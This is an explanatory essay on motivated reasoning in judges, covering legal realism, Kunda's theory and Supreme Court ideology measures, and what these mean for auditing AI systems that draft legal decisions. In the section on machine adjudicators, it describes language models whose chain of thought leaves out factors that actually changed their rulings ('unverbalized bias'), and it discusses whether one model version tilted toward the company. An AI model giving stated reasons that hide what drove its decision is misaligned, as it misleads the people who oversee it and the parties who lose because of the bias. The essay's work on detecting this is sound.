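# Motivated Reasoning in Human Judges and What It Teaches About Auditing AI That Decides Cases

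## Deciding first and giving reasons afterwards

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence or arguments differently because of the conclusion one would like to reach, often without noticing. Critics of the courts have long suspected that judges do this, choosing a result first and then searching the doctrine (the rules, tests and precedents a judge may cite) for support. The classic form of this suspicion is legal realism, a view prominent in the United States from the 1920s, which holds that rules alone often do not explain what judges decide. The opposing approach, formalism, is to decide cases by applying legal rules to facts, without regard to sympathy or policy. Researchers have since tested the realist claim on real judges, with mixed results, and several well-known effects shrank or vanished in later studies. Courts, arbitration bodies and benefits agencies now also use AI systems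 to draft decisions. Because these systems produce reasons along with results, the same suspicion applies to them.

A dispute over about $60 shows how much discretion the law can leave. A customer of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, had a payment card that had been idle since 2022 when a charge to an online payment processor appeared on it. The customer contested the charge and noted that Lemon had produced no authentication evidence tying the payment to the customer. Federico Ast and two colleagues at Kleros, a company that runs a dispute-resolution platform, describe the case in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*.

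A judge could write a respectable-looking opinion for either side. A judge ruling for the customer could reason that a dormant card, a sudden charge and a company with no records to show make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win unless the other side answers it, and that Lemon has not answered it. A judge ruling for Lemon could reason that the customer carries the burden of proof and that a weak defence does not meet that burden for her. The judge could add that the money went to a legitimate processor, which fits a data breach at some third party better than a failure by Lemon.

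Now suppose that the judge who ruled for Lemon is known to have little patience with consumer claims. There could still be very different explanations for the ruling. The judge may be openly biased, and willing to admit to ruling against such customers because they are a nuisance. Or the judge may be acting strategically, believing that the law favours the customer but deliberately writing the opposite opinion, perhaps to shield a young industry. The judge may also sincerely think claimants must prove everything from the record, and would think so whoever benefited, in which case the two judges honestly disagree about the law. Or the judge may have misread a date. Errors of that kind are random, so over many cases they should help customers about as often as they hurt them.

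In motivated reasoning, the judge is trying to get the case right and feels impartial, but finds the burden-of-proof argument more convincing than if it had helped the customer. *Moral Character Judgments and Motivated Cognition in Legal Reasoning* (Strohmaier and de Jong, 2023) distinguishes motivated reasoning from strategy in the same way, assuming that legal decision-makers typically act in good faith and do not notice their motives influencing them. People often call this rationalization, but that word is better kept for giving reasons that did not produce the result. A strategic judge rationalizes knowingly, while a motivated judge may not be rationalizing at all, because the judge may have needed those reasons to reach the result.

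### Kunda's account

That last possibility comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's review article *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which gave the subject its standard theory. Kunda defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task, and divided such motives into two kinds. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their views relied less on the evidence that came first when they judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. A person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses the beliefs and methods that seem most likely to yield it.

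Kunda proposed that the mechanism is a biased search of memory. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion looks for beliefs and rules that would support it, and sometimes combines them into new beliefs that support it better. They don't realise that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they would have recalled a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from earlier researchers.

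People draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and often they cannot. Kunda and two colleagues led extraverts and introverts to believe that either extraversion or introversion was beneficial. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was beneficial, but their actual history limited the shift, and in every condition the extraverts still rated themselves well above the introverts. In a related study, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall their own introverted behaviour.

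Applied to courts, the theory implies that a judge's preferred result should matter little where the law allows one plausible line of reasoning and more where it allows two, as in the card dispute. Outsiders are also least likely to notice the preference's influence when there are two. The Open University's *Empirical evidence* makes this point about hard cases in general.

Psychologists in the 1970s offered a serious alternative to Kunda's account. They argued that every supposed instance of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives, since people may reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions look more plausible given what they already believe. A judge who has seen many false claims about card charges might doubt this one without wanting any particular outcome. Kunda replied by citing experiments in which people argue against their own opinions and then move towards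 the position they argued. They do so only when they are in a state of arousal that they can't attribute to something else, which is hard to explain by prior beliefs alone. This is a good answer for those experiments, but it helps less with a judge, because nobody measures a judge's arousal during deliberation and an observer sees only the ruling.

### What the stated reasons cannot settle

A judge's stated reasons are the justification the judge gives, normally in a written opinion. The opinion in favour of Lemon could read the same, word for word, whether its writer was a strategist, a sincere believer in strict proof or a motivated reasoner. If Kunda is right, a motivated reasoner tries to build a justification that would satisfy a neutral reader, so we should expect a careful, well-cited opinion from that judge as well as from an impartial one. Asking the judge would also be of little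 use, because a motivated judge would sincerely deny having reasoned that way.

Comparing groups can sometimes reveal an influence that no single answer does. In 2006, Balcetis and Dunning showed people a figure that could be read as the letter B or the number 13, and each person's reading determined whether they would drink orange juice or a foul health drink. According to the Open University, when B meant juice, 18 of 25 participants reported a B and none a 13. When B meant the health drink, 9 of 38 reported a B and 23 a 13. The figure does look like a B, so anyone who reported one could defend that answer, and only the difference between the groups shows that the drink influenced the responses. The counts alone do not show how many people saw what they wanted to see and how many deliberately misreported what they saw.

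An audit of a judge needs the same kind of contrast, and it has to bring together the results, the reasons, and the factors that caused the results. Results alone prove little, because a judge who finds for companies in nineteen cases out of twenty may be receiving weak claims or applying a strict view of proof to everyone. To find causes, the auditor can use a matched pair, which is two versions of one case that differ only in one fact. For example, the cardholder could be a retired nurse in one version and a currency speculator in the other. Occupation has no bearing on who made the charge, so it is an extra-legal factor, a feature of the case that should not affect the result under the governing law. If the nurse tends to win and the speculator tends to lose, over enough repetitions to rule out chance, then occupation is affecting the result.

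If the judge treats Lemon's missing records as decisive for the nurse but irrelevant for the speculator, the judge is giving the same argument different weight depending on whom it helps, as motivated reasoning predicts. A judge who honestly holds a strict view of proof would rule against both. Deliberate strategy is harder to rule out because it could produce exactly the same pattern. Distinguishing it from motivated reasoning usually requires private evidence such as drafts or notes.

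### A definition that fits machines

A machine adjudicator is an AI system, usually a language model, that applies written rules to the facts of a case and gives or drafts a decision. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Many current models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes its answer from both the case file and the chain of thought, so the working can affect the decision.

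A model's chain of thought may not record how it decided, even though it comes before the answer. The model can use it to justify an answer that the case file had already made likely, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it mentions every influence. Researchers have found factors that change a model's decisions but that the model never cites as reasons in its chain of thought, and they call such a factor an unverbalized bias.

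Motivated reasoning in a machine adjudicator can be defined by behaviour alone, without settling whether the system wants anything. The system engages in it when the side a result favours changes how the system weighs reasons, although the governing law makes no such difference. The law often does treat the sides differently, and a criminal court that demands more of the prosecution than of the defence is following its rules. The definition also avoids the dispute between Kunda and the critics, since it covers bias that comes from learned expectations as well as bias that comes from anything resembling a wish, a distinction that hardly matters to the party who loses because of the bias.

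Both rulings in the card dispute came from language models. Ast and colleagues gave the models 99 Lemon disputes, with the same instructions that Kleros's human jurors had received. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found for the customer in the card case, while its successor, Opus 4.8, found for Lemon. The two versions disagreed in 11 of the 99 cases, and ten of those rulings went from the customer to Lemon. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur a little over 1 percent of the time, so symmetrical random error is a poor explanation. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in only three cases, compared with 14 for Opus 4.7.

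The Kleros team read the reasoning in the changed cases and concluded that the newer version applied a stricter and more consistent theory of the burden of proof. If so, the versions differ as two honest judges might. But this conclusion relies on the models' stated reasons, and the newer version also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, whereas many legal systems resolve unclear standard terms against the business that drafted them. A better test would have Lemon sue a customer on an equally thin record, to see whether the newer version still applied its strict theory of proof when that hurt the company. The team also has a commercial interest, since its article recommends panels of many models and Kleros sells decisions by panel.

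### Where AI now drafts decisions

The most fully documented machine adjudicator in use belongs to the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that administers private dispute resolution. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker rule on their dispute, and the ruling is called an award. The association opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes with no live hearing (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It trained the system on its own construction awards, from more than 1,500 cases according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*. The tool has since become available for commercial cases. Both sides must agree to use it.

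The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure. The parties submit position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises these, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then writes an overview of the case, with the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline, and the parties comment on it for a human arbitrator. After that, the parties see nothing until the end. The system summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summaries. The system then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. Finally, the system drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises where necessary and issues.

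A person makes the final decision, but receives a proposed result with its justification already attached. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of machine output, and cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when it may be wrong. The parties cannot check for this because they never see the draft, so they cannot know what the arbitrator changed. There may also be few awards to examine. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not issued its first one as of March 2026, partly because both parties must consent to its use. In Canada, a court has set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect such reliance without glaring signs like invented citations.

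Of 112 US federal judges in a Northwestern University survey, more than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work and about 22 percent used AI daily or weekly, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported. Those figures cover any use, including research. Learned Hand, a product that drafts orders and research memos with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, comes closer to deciding cases. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing it in February 2026, mainly in civil cases, according to CalMatters. Its maker told KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) that court systems in ten states use it and that it checks every sentence of a draft order against the cited sources. This check can catch a precedent that does not exist, but it does not show whether a cited precedent had anything to do with the result. The county's district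 attorney has also expressed concern that AI-written tentative rulings could subtly sway judges.

Official policy elsewhere is cautious and sometimes late. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, says that AI will support but not replace judicial decision-making. The same month, Mawson (2026) reported in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that judges in South Africa were already using AI while the judiciary's policy was still a draft. One judge had used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments.

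Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that US government agencies decide more cases a year than all federal courts combined. Many of those cases concern people with little money to contest a mistake. In March 2026, Nevada began rolling out a Google tool to process appeals over unemployment benefits, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it (Associated Press, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical*, 2026). Michigan uses an AI case reader on food-aid applications. The state's earlier automated system for unemployment benefits, from 2013, wrongly accused many people, and the lawsuits ended in repayments and damages (Daily Press, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026).

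## What the legal realists claimed

In the 1920s and 1930s, the legal realists turned the suspicion about judges into an argument with three premises. First, statutes, precedents and the accepted rules for reading them often support more than one result. Second, when they do, something else must explain the judge's choice. Third, the judge writes the opinion to justify a result already reached. The leading realists stressed different premises and disagreed about how many cases the argument covers.

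### The hunch and the opinion

The law professor Max Radin argued in a 1925 article, as Hutcheson recounted in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), that a judge hears the case, decides which way it ought to go, and then looks for a legal category that will produce that result. The opinion comes afterwards, and the hard part is stating reasons that will be accepted. Radin thought the judge's preference came from training, much of it in law, and from experience and general outlook, rather than from whim.

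Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench, offered his own practice as evidence. He decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In difficult ones he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for the hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding". He distinguished the decision from what he called the "apologia" for it. In one patent case, the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was a true invention or only a mechanical improvement. Hutcheson told them he would give his mind a chance to hunch it out. He got his hunch, found for the patent holder, and wrote an opinion so full of legal argument that both sides accepted the result. Their acceptance shows that he could write persuasively for a result he had reached by feel, but not that his hunch was right.

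Hutcheson defended judges' use of hunches. He wrote that a lawyer follows only the hunches that help the client, while a judge has "a roving commission to find the just solution". In Kunda's terms, he was claiming that judges have an accuracy goal, but a motivated judge would claim the same.

Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, extended the claim from hard cases to judging in general. *Law and the Modern Mind* (1949), first published in 1930, argues that people usually begin with a rough conclusion and then look for premises to support it. Frank saw no reason why judges should be different. He believed that they work backwards "in most cases", but that they hold their conclusions tentatively. Anyone who cannot find acceptable premises will drop the conclusion and try another, unless they are "arbitrary or mad". Kunda described much the same limit sixty years after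 the book first appeared.

Frank's best evidence was a study by a professor named Tulin, which compared how courts in different states treated drunk, speeding drivers who ran someone over and injured them badly. In some states, including Iowa, courts held that this was not "assault with intent to kill" without proof that the driver meant to kill. In others, including Georgia, courts held that reckless disregard for life was equivalent to intent. Iowa's statute on reckless driving allowed a stiff sentence, but Georgia's allowed only a mild one. By reading the assault statute broadly, Georgia courts could punish the driver about as severely as Iowa courts did. Frank concluded that both had started with the punishment they thought adequate and reasoned back to a definition of intent.

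The pattern is evidence against the view that the definition came first, although a comparison of several states cannot rule out coincidence. It also shows how hard it is to say when a hunch has gone wrong. Wanting to punish a dangerous driver adequately is not prejudice, but Georgia's legislature had set a mild penalty for reckless driving, and a court that wants a heavier one is replacing the legislature's choice with its own.

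Frank thought that legal rules partly produce a judge's hunches, and he conceded in a footnote that rules also help the judge check whether a hunch is proper. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, quoted in Scordato (2012), summarizes the realists as seeing rules as a way to legitimate decisions "reached without regard for the rules", but even Frank's claim was weaker than that. Frank thought the other influences on hunches were often too personal for labels such as politics or class. A witness's cough or twang might stir a painful memory and change what the judge hears, recalls or believes. An appeal court would seldom detect this, because it has only a transcript and usually accepts the trial judge's findings of fact.

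### How much choice the law leaves

Karl Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia, supplied the best-known evidence that legal materials support more than one result. *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision* (Llewellyn, 1950) began with two equally accepted ways to read a precedent. One binds later courts only to what was strictly necessary for the past case's outcome, so any difference in the facts is a reason to set the case aside. The other binds them to the whole rule on which the earlier court relied. In a single day's opinions from one good state court, Llewellyn found 26 ways of handling earlier cases, all of which he considered correct. He thought a disputed point of law has "two, three, or ten" correct answers.

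Statutes leave similar room. Courts interpret them using canons, which are general maxims about how to read legal texts. Llewellyn listed 28 pairs of opposing canons under the headings "thrust" and "parry". One thrust is "Expression of one thing excludes another", and its parry is that a list may only give examples. Another is "Every word and clause must be given effect", but its parry lets a court reject words as "surplusage" if they got in by mistake or clash with the rest of the statute. A third requires courts to give effect to plain language, but its parry makes an exception "when literal interpretation would lead to absurd or mischievous consequences".

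Suppose a by-law bans cars, motorcycles and trucks from a park, and someone rides in on an electric scooter. A judge who wants to acquit can point out that the list leaves out scooters, while one who wants to convict can read the list as examples of motor traffic.

Llewellyn's list exaggerates this freedom because many of the parries are exceptions to the thrust rather than contradictions of it. For example, "follow plain language unless the result is absurd" is a single coherent rule, and it leaves a judge no choice when the words are plain and the result is sensible. But the judge still has to decide what counts as absurd, and a preference can influence that decision.

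Llewellyn thought many appeals were not open in practice. He estimated that in about six out of ten, the court feels the sense of the situation so clearly that lining up the authorities is close to automatic. As the judge reads one case, "a distinction leaps to the eye", and the language of another seems to state the true rule, whether or not that case is really in point. A judge engaged in motivated reasoning would have the same experience, so the feeling that a case is closed does not prove that the law settled it.

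The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart located the limit in the words of the rule. In the late 1950s he imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. The word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning that includes ordinary cars, and a penumbra of doubtful cases such as roller skates. The rule settles cases in the core, and the judge must choose only in the penumbra. Llewellyn, who had used the same word a few years earlier, drew the line less firmly. He wrote that a court could read "vehicle" in a statute of 1840 to include an automobile "when sense so suggests". So if a statute was old enough, whether it covered even a car could depend on a judgement about purpose.

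Hart's distinction also suggests that the realists worked from an unusual sample, since people seldom litigate over the core. Tamanaha (2010), in *Balanced Realism on Judging*, notes that even Richard Posner, a judge famous for his realism, accepted this point. Most disputes never reach a court because the likely result is clear, and most rulings draw no appeal because a precedent or statute controls them. A scholar who reads only appellate opinions will therefore find the law much less settled than it is for the people who obey it.

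Frank had already found a gap in this reply. In a preface to the later printing, he divided the realists into rule sceptics, such as Llewellyn, who studied the upper courts, and fact sceptics, such as himself, who were mainly interested in trials. The facts are normally fixed on appeal, and Frank agreed that able lawyers correctly guess most appeal results. At trial, a court cannot apply even a precise rule about driving on the right side of the road until somebody decides which witness to believe. He thought this made most lawsuits unpredictable before trial. In *Are Judges Human?* he also called even the rules of property and commercial law "often amazingly unsettled" on close inspection.

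Modak-Truran (2001), in *A Pragmatic Justification of the Judicial Hunch*, observed that scholars overwhelmingly agree that law is indeterminate but disagree about what that means. It may mean less than the realists supposed. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, argues that good arguments on both sides show only that lawyers with ordinary abilities, training and resources often cannot tell which answer is right, not that the law lacks a right answer. Etchemendy thinks the realists needed no more than this for their practical programme. It also makes auditing difficult, because an auditor who cannot identify the right answer has to compare rulings with one another instead of checking them against it.

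### Discovery and justification

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished two questions that the realists tended to conflate: how a judge came upon a result (discovery) and whether good reasons support it (justification). Hutcheson had compared the judge's hunch to Newton's leap from a falling apple to a falling moon, and nobody rejects the theory of gravitation because of how Newton came to it. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Debiasing Strategies and Judicial Decision-Making*, makes a related point about the syllogism, in which a rule and a set of facts yield a conclusion. Some legal theorists treat it as a model of how judges should justify decisions, and finding that judges think in some other order does not refute such a model.

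This is a good answer to anyone who infers that a decision was lawless just because it began with a hunch. But the comparison with science makes legal justification seem like a stricter test than it is. A wrong guess about gravity fails when someone checks it against the motion of the planets. When legal materials can justify either result, as they did in the Lemon card dispute, either hunch passes the test, and the judge's hunch decides who wins. Justification protects the losing side only to the extent that some results cannot be justified. Frank's judge abandons a conclusion if he cannot find premises to support it, and Hutcheson admitted that a judge can never quite invent a new category, so both men thought the test ruled out some results, though neither measured how many.

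A hunch followed by reasons is therefore a fault only when an extra-legal factor drives the hunch and the reasons do not correct it. Suppose a judge distrusts a witness because of her accent. While drafting the opinion, the judge may notice that the documents confirm her story and change the ruling, in which case writing out the reasons has corrected the bias. But if the judge finds a respectable ground for discounting the documents, the written reasons only hide the bias.

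### Trained intuition

Llewellyn thought the hunch itself could be a product of legal skill. His "sense of the situation", usually called situation sense, is a trained feel for what type of dispute this is and what solution would work for disputes of that type. He contrasted it with the "fireside" equities of a particular controversy, where a court may mistake "accidental sympathy" for justice. In the card dispute, a judge using situation sense would consider how to resolve disputes over unexplained charges when the company keeps the records, while a judge swayed by the fireside equities would consider whether this customer seems nice. Llewellyn also thought conscience limited the judge's freedom. A court could properly use the leeway in the authorities only to serve what it honestly saw as the sense of the situation, and could stretch them further only when the need was greater.

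Tamanaha recounts that by 1960 Llewellyn estimated that a skilled lawyer should correctly predict eight out of ten appeals. Llewellyn credited several "steadying factors", including a legal education that makes judges see things through "law spectacles", the moderating effect of sitting with colleagues, and the wish to avoid reversal. Predictability alone does not prove his explanation right, since a court with a constant bias would be just as predictable.

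Later writers on expertise have given the idea some support. Berger (2013), in *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch*, draws on research that defines intuition as recognising a pattern stored in memory, and accepts that intuition can mislead a judge as well as help. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats intuition as a skill that, when good, repeatedly guides a person to the correct path. But to acquire such a skill, people need to learn when they were wrong, and Peluso Lopes points out that judges often get little timely feedback.

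### Whether anyone was a formalist

Tamanaha argues that the generation of formalists the realists supposedly overthrew, who believed that judges mechanically deduce the single right answer, is largely an invention. In 1881 the law dean William Hammond wrote that the authorities in an honest judge's opinion often had "very little to do with the decision". In 1893 Walter Coles matched the political backgrounds of Supreme Court justices with their rulings. Frank himself quoted James Kent, a leading judge of a century earlier, who said that he first saw where justice lay and then "almost always found principles suited to my view of the case".

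Tamanaha traces the story to Roscoe Pound, later dean of Harvard Law School, who in 1908 described American judging in terms better suited to German legal science. Left-wing scholars revived the story in the 1970s and popularised the name "formalism". Apart from one casual use of the word, Tamanaha found no law journal article with "formalism" or "formalist" in its title before 1968, but he found 68 from the 1990s.

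Quotations from selected writers can show that realistic views were respectable, but not how common they were. Hutcheson remembered encountering both views. His university taught him to picture the judge's intellect as a "cold logic engine", which is close to formalism. But when he was still a very young lawyer, an older judge shocked him by announcing from the bench that he would wait for his hunch. A comment on the blog Balkinization (2008), apparently by the philosopher Brian Leiter, objects that nothing of philosophical importance depends on this history, because formalism is a conception of judging that still has plenty of adherents.

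Tamanaha argues that most jurists, then and now, hold what he calls balanced realism, the view that judges mostly follow the law but have real choices in some cases, and that their politics and biases sometimes influence those choices. If he is right, a study that finds some influence of politics or sympathy refutes almost nobody. The serious positions differ on how large the influence is and in what kinds of cases it appears.

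### What each view predicts

Researchers could give judges pairs of cases that differ only in how likeable one party is. If Hart is right, likeability should have little effect where the facts are agreed and fall within the core of the rule, though it may have more in the penumbra. If Frank is right, likeability should affect what judges find to be the facts when witnesses conflict, even under a clear rule. An experiment that gives judges settled facts therefore cannot test Frank's main claim.

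If legal training builds situation sense, as Llewellyn's theory holds, judges should be less swayed by irrelevant sympathies than lay people are, and judges with opposed politics should still agree on most ordinary legal questions. Training should make little difference if a judge's hunches are ordinary human reactions. Experimenters have since tested Llewellyn's prediction on sitting judges.

If political preferences fill the gaps in the law, a judge's party should predict votes in cases where judges disagree. Frank thought categories like party were too crude, and would expect judges of the same party to differ widely. A strong link between party and votes would therefore support realism in general but count against Frank's version. A balanced realist would expect the link to be weaker in routine cases than in the Supreme Court, which mostly chooses its own cases and tends to choose hard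 ones.

The realists' view of opinions can also be tested. If an opinion only justifies a decision already made, requiring judges to write one should not change who wins. If searching for reasons leads judges to reject bad hunches, irrelevant facts should matter less when they have to write. And if the canons are merely tools, a judge should cite a canon in one case and the opposing canon in the next, depending on which helps the preferred side. Researchers can look for this pattern in statistical studies of canon use.

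## Reading preferences from votes

*All Relationships Dissipate Except This* (Segal, 2017) describes an early test of whether a judge's party predicts votes. In 1961 Stuart Nagel compared Democratic and Republican judges on state and federal supreme courts in cases where the judges disagreed. Democrats voted significantly more liberally in 12 of 15 areas of law. Nagel also asked judges about policy, and those who gave more liberal answers were more likely to vote liberally.

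Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth's attitudinal model, set out in a 1993 book, builds on this link. It holds that Supreme Court justices vote according to their policy preferences about the facts of the case. In a passage quoted in *Linking Party to Judicial Ideology in American Courts*, they wrote that William Rehnquist voted as he did because he was extremely conservative, and Thurgood Marshall because he was extremely liberal. The theory suits the Supreme Court best because its justices serve for life, choose their own cases and have no court above them. A trial judge who followed policy preferences as freely could expect to be reversed.

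Even if the attitudinal model predicted every vote correctly, that would not establish motivated reasoning, because the model fits a justice who knowingly votes for a policy as well as it fits a motivated reasoner.

### Scores from newspaper editorials

Early tests of the theory often inferred justices' preferences from their votes. This is circular. If Rehnquist counts as conservative because he voted conservatively, his conservatism cannot explain those votes. To avoid this, Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, collected editorials about each justice published between nomination and confirmation in four newspapers, two left of centre and two right of centre.

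Coders marked the relevant paragraphs as liberal, moderate or conservative. A nominee's score was the number of liberal paragraphs minus the number of conservative ones, divided by the total of all three kinds. Six liberal, two moderate and two conservative paragraphs would give a score of 0.4.

Segal and Cover then compared these scores with how often each justice voted liberally in civil liberties cases from 1953 to 1988. The correlation was 0.80, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Psychologists typically find a correlation of about 0.3 between people's attitudes and their behaviour. But Segal and Cover had only eighteen justices, so one or two unusual ones could have changed the result a lot.

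The figure changed as researchers added justices. It fell to 0.69 when they extended the data back to 1946, and was 0.76 for the 35 justices from Earl Warren to Ruth Bader Ginsburg. *Measuring political preferences*, a "methodological audit" by Epstein and Mershon, found that the scores worked well for civil liberties cases between 1969 and 1985 but poorly for an earlier period. Segal found a correlation of 0.94 for the eight justices serving just before the 2016 term. Segal suggests that the Court may have become more ideological, but also that presidents now choose nominees more carefully and that editorial writers know more about them. If the last explanation is right, the measurement has improved and the justices may not have changed.

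The political scientist Howard Gillman complained that Segal and Spaeth had rested their case on civil liberties, where the model works best, and challenged them to try a sample of all the Court's decisions. When they did, the correlation fell only from 0.758 to 0.757. This was an effective reply, but a pooled figure can hide differences between subjects. Other researchers separated the subjects and found that the editorial scores correlated at about 0.6 with votes on civil rights and civil liberties, but only 0.43 with votes on economic cases and 0.33 with votes on federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. In *How Will They Vote?*, Cameron and Park combined the editorial scores with indicators from a scale developed for members of Congress, and predicted nominees' later votes much better than earlier measures had.

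These correlations compare justices' overall records. On Segal's chart of the eight recent justices, each cast between about 30 and 70 percent of their votes in the conservative direction, so even the most liberal justice took the conservative side in roughly three or more cases out of ten. A correlation of 0.94 means that the editorials put the justices in nearly the right order, not that ideology decided 94 percent of the votes.

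Although the scores are independent of a justice's votes on the Court, they also reflect the justice's view of law. Editorial writers read a nominee's earlier rulings and speeches. When they call a nominee conservative, they may mean that the nominee wants lower taxes or believes judges should stick closely to the constitutional text, and those views often go together.

### Estimating a position from votes

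Scores based on editorials give one number per justice, fixed before the first vote. To get a finer measure, political scientists estimate each voter's ideal point, a position on a scale inferred from the pattern of votes. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, derive the method from a simple model in which policies lie along a line and each justice prefers the policy closest to their own position.

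Call the justice's position θ. If the Court affirms the lower court's decision, the resulting policy is at point a, and if it reverses, the policy is at point r. A justice's dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance, so the advantage of reversing is

(θ − a)² − (θ − r)² = (a² − r²) + 2(r − a)θ.

The first term on the right depends only on the case, so call it α. Call the multiplier of θ, which is 2(r − a), β. Martin and Quinn add a random disturbance for everything else that might affect the vote, and assume that it follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The probability that the justice votes to reverse is then

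P(reverse) = Φ(α + βθ),

where Φ is the function that turns a point on the bell curve into a probability. It turns 0 into 50 percent, 1 into 84 percent and −1 into 16 percent.

Suppose a lower court has upheld a police search. Affirming would leave a fairly conservative policy at a = 0.4, and reversing would put a more moderate one at r = 0. Then α = 0.16 and β = −0.8. The table applies the formula to five justices who sat together in the 1980s, using positions that Martin and Quinn estimated by assuming each justice's position stayed constant. Negative positions are liberal.

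| Justice | Position (θ) | α + βθ | Chance of voting to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | −2.02 | 1.78 | 96% |
| Blackmun | −0.04 | 0.19 | 58% |
| White | 0.42 | −0.18 | 43% |
| O'Connor | 1.33 | −0.90 | 18% |
| Rehnquist | 3.00 | −2.24 | 1% |

A justice at 0.2, halfway between the two policies, would be equally likely to vote either way. The size of β determines how sharply the case divides the justices. In a case with β near zero, perhaps a technical dispute about shipping contracts, Marshall and Rehnquist would have about the same chance of voting to reverse.

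Nobody knows α, β or θ beforehand, so the computer starts from rough guesses, adjusts the case numbers to fit the justices' positions, adjusts the positions to fit the cases, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. The votes don't show which end of the scale is liberal, because reversing the signs of all the positions and all the βs would fit just as well. Martin and Quinn set the direction themselves by giving the program starting expectations for a few well-known justices, with William Douglas on the left and Rehnquist on the right.

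Martin and Quinn's main innovation was to let justices' positions change over time. They assumed that a justice's position each term equals last term's position plus a small random step, so the estimate can drift but rarely jumps. They applied this model to 29 justices and 3,450 divided cases from 1953 to 1999. Harry Blackmun, whom Richard Nixon appointed, began well to the right of centre and retired well to the left, while Potter Stewart hardly moved. Researchers now routinely use the Martin-Quinn scores, which extend back to the 1937 term.

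The drift may have occurred because Blackmun changed his mind, or because he reacted to new colleagues or a different mix of cases. Martin and Quinn leave the cause open, and note that if justices vote strategically, the scores describe how they behave rather than what they sincerely prefer.

### What the scores leave unexplained

Ideal points bring back the circularity that Segal and Cover had tried to remove. Clarence Thomas has an extreme score because he voted with the conservative justices more consistently than almost anyone, so the score summarises those votes and cannot explain them. Martin and Quinn's positions match the percentage of conservative votes better than the editorial scores do, which isn't very surprising, since the positions and the percentage come from largely the same votes. It is fair to use a score from past terms to predict future votes, but successful prediction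 shows only that a justice is consistent, and a justice with a fixed theory of interpretation would be consistent too.

The fit is moderate, even though the models were fitted to these same votes. The changing-position model classified 76 percent of the decisions correctly, and holding each justice's position fixed gave 74 percent. Predicting a reversal every time would have given 63 percent, the share of cases in which the Court reversed.

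All of these were divided cases, because Martin and Quinn left out unanimous ones, which give no information about how the justices differ. This is sensible for measuring those differences, but it removes many of the cases in which the law might have led justices to vote together despite them. A reader who sees only the divided cases will overestimate how much ideology matters to the Court's work as a whole. But a unanimous vote does not prove that the law decided the case, since nine justices with different politics may all dislike the same outcome.

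The Court also hears mostly hard cases, often ones on which lower courts have disagreed, so a strong link between ideology and votes there is weak evidence of a similar link in a county court or a benefits office, where most files are routine. Researchers can study something closer to ordinary judging in courts that assign cases to judges at random.

A single scale from liberal to conservative may also be too simple to explain the justices' votes. *Do the Justices Vote Like Policy Makers?* compares those votes with the positions of two frequent participants in Supreme Court cases, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the US Chamber of Commerce. If the justices were voting on policy alone, their alignments should resemble the division between supporters and opponents of these groups. The alignments differed substantially from that pattern, and a close reading of the cases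 suggested that both competing policy aims and disagreements about legal method were responsible. Antonin Scalia, for example, sits near the conservative end of the scale, but his 2004 opinion in *Crawford v. Washington* relied on the original meaning of the Constitution to strengthen criminal defendants' right to confront the witnesses against them.

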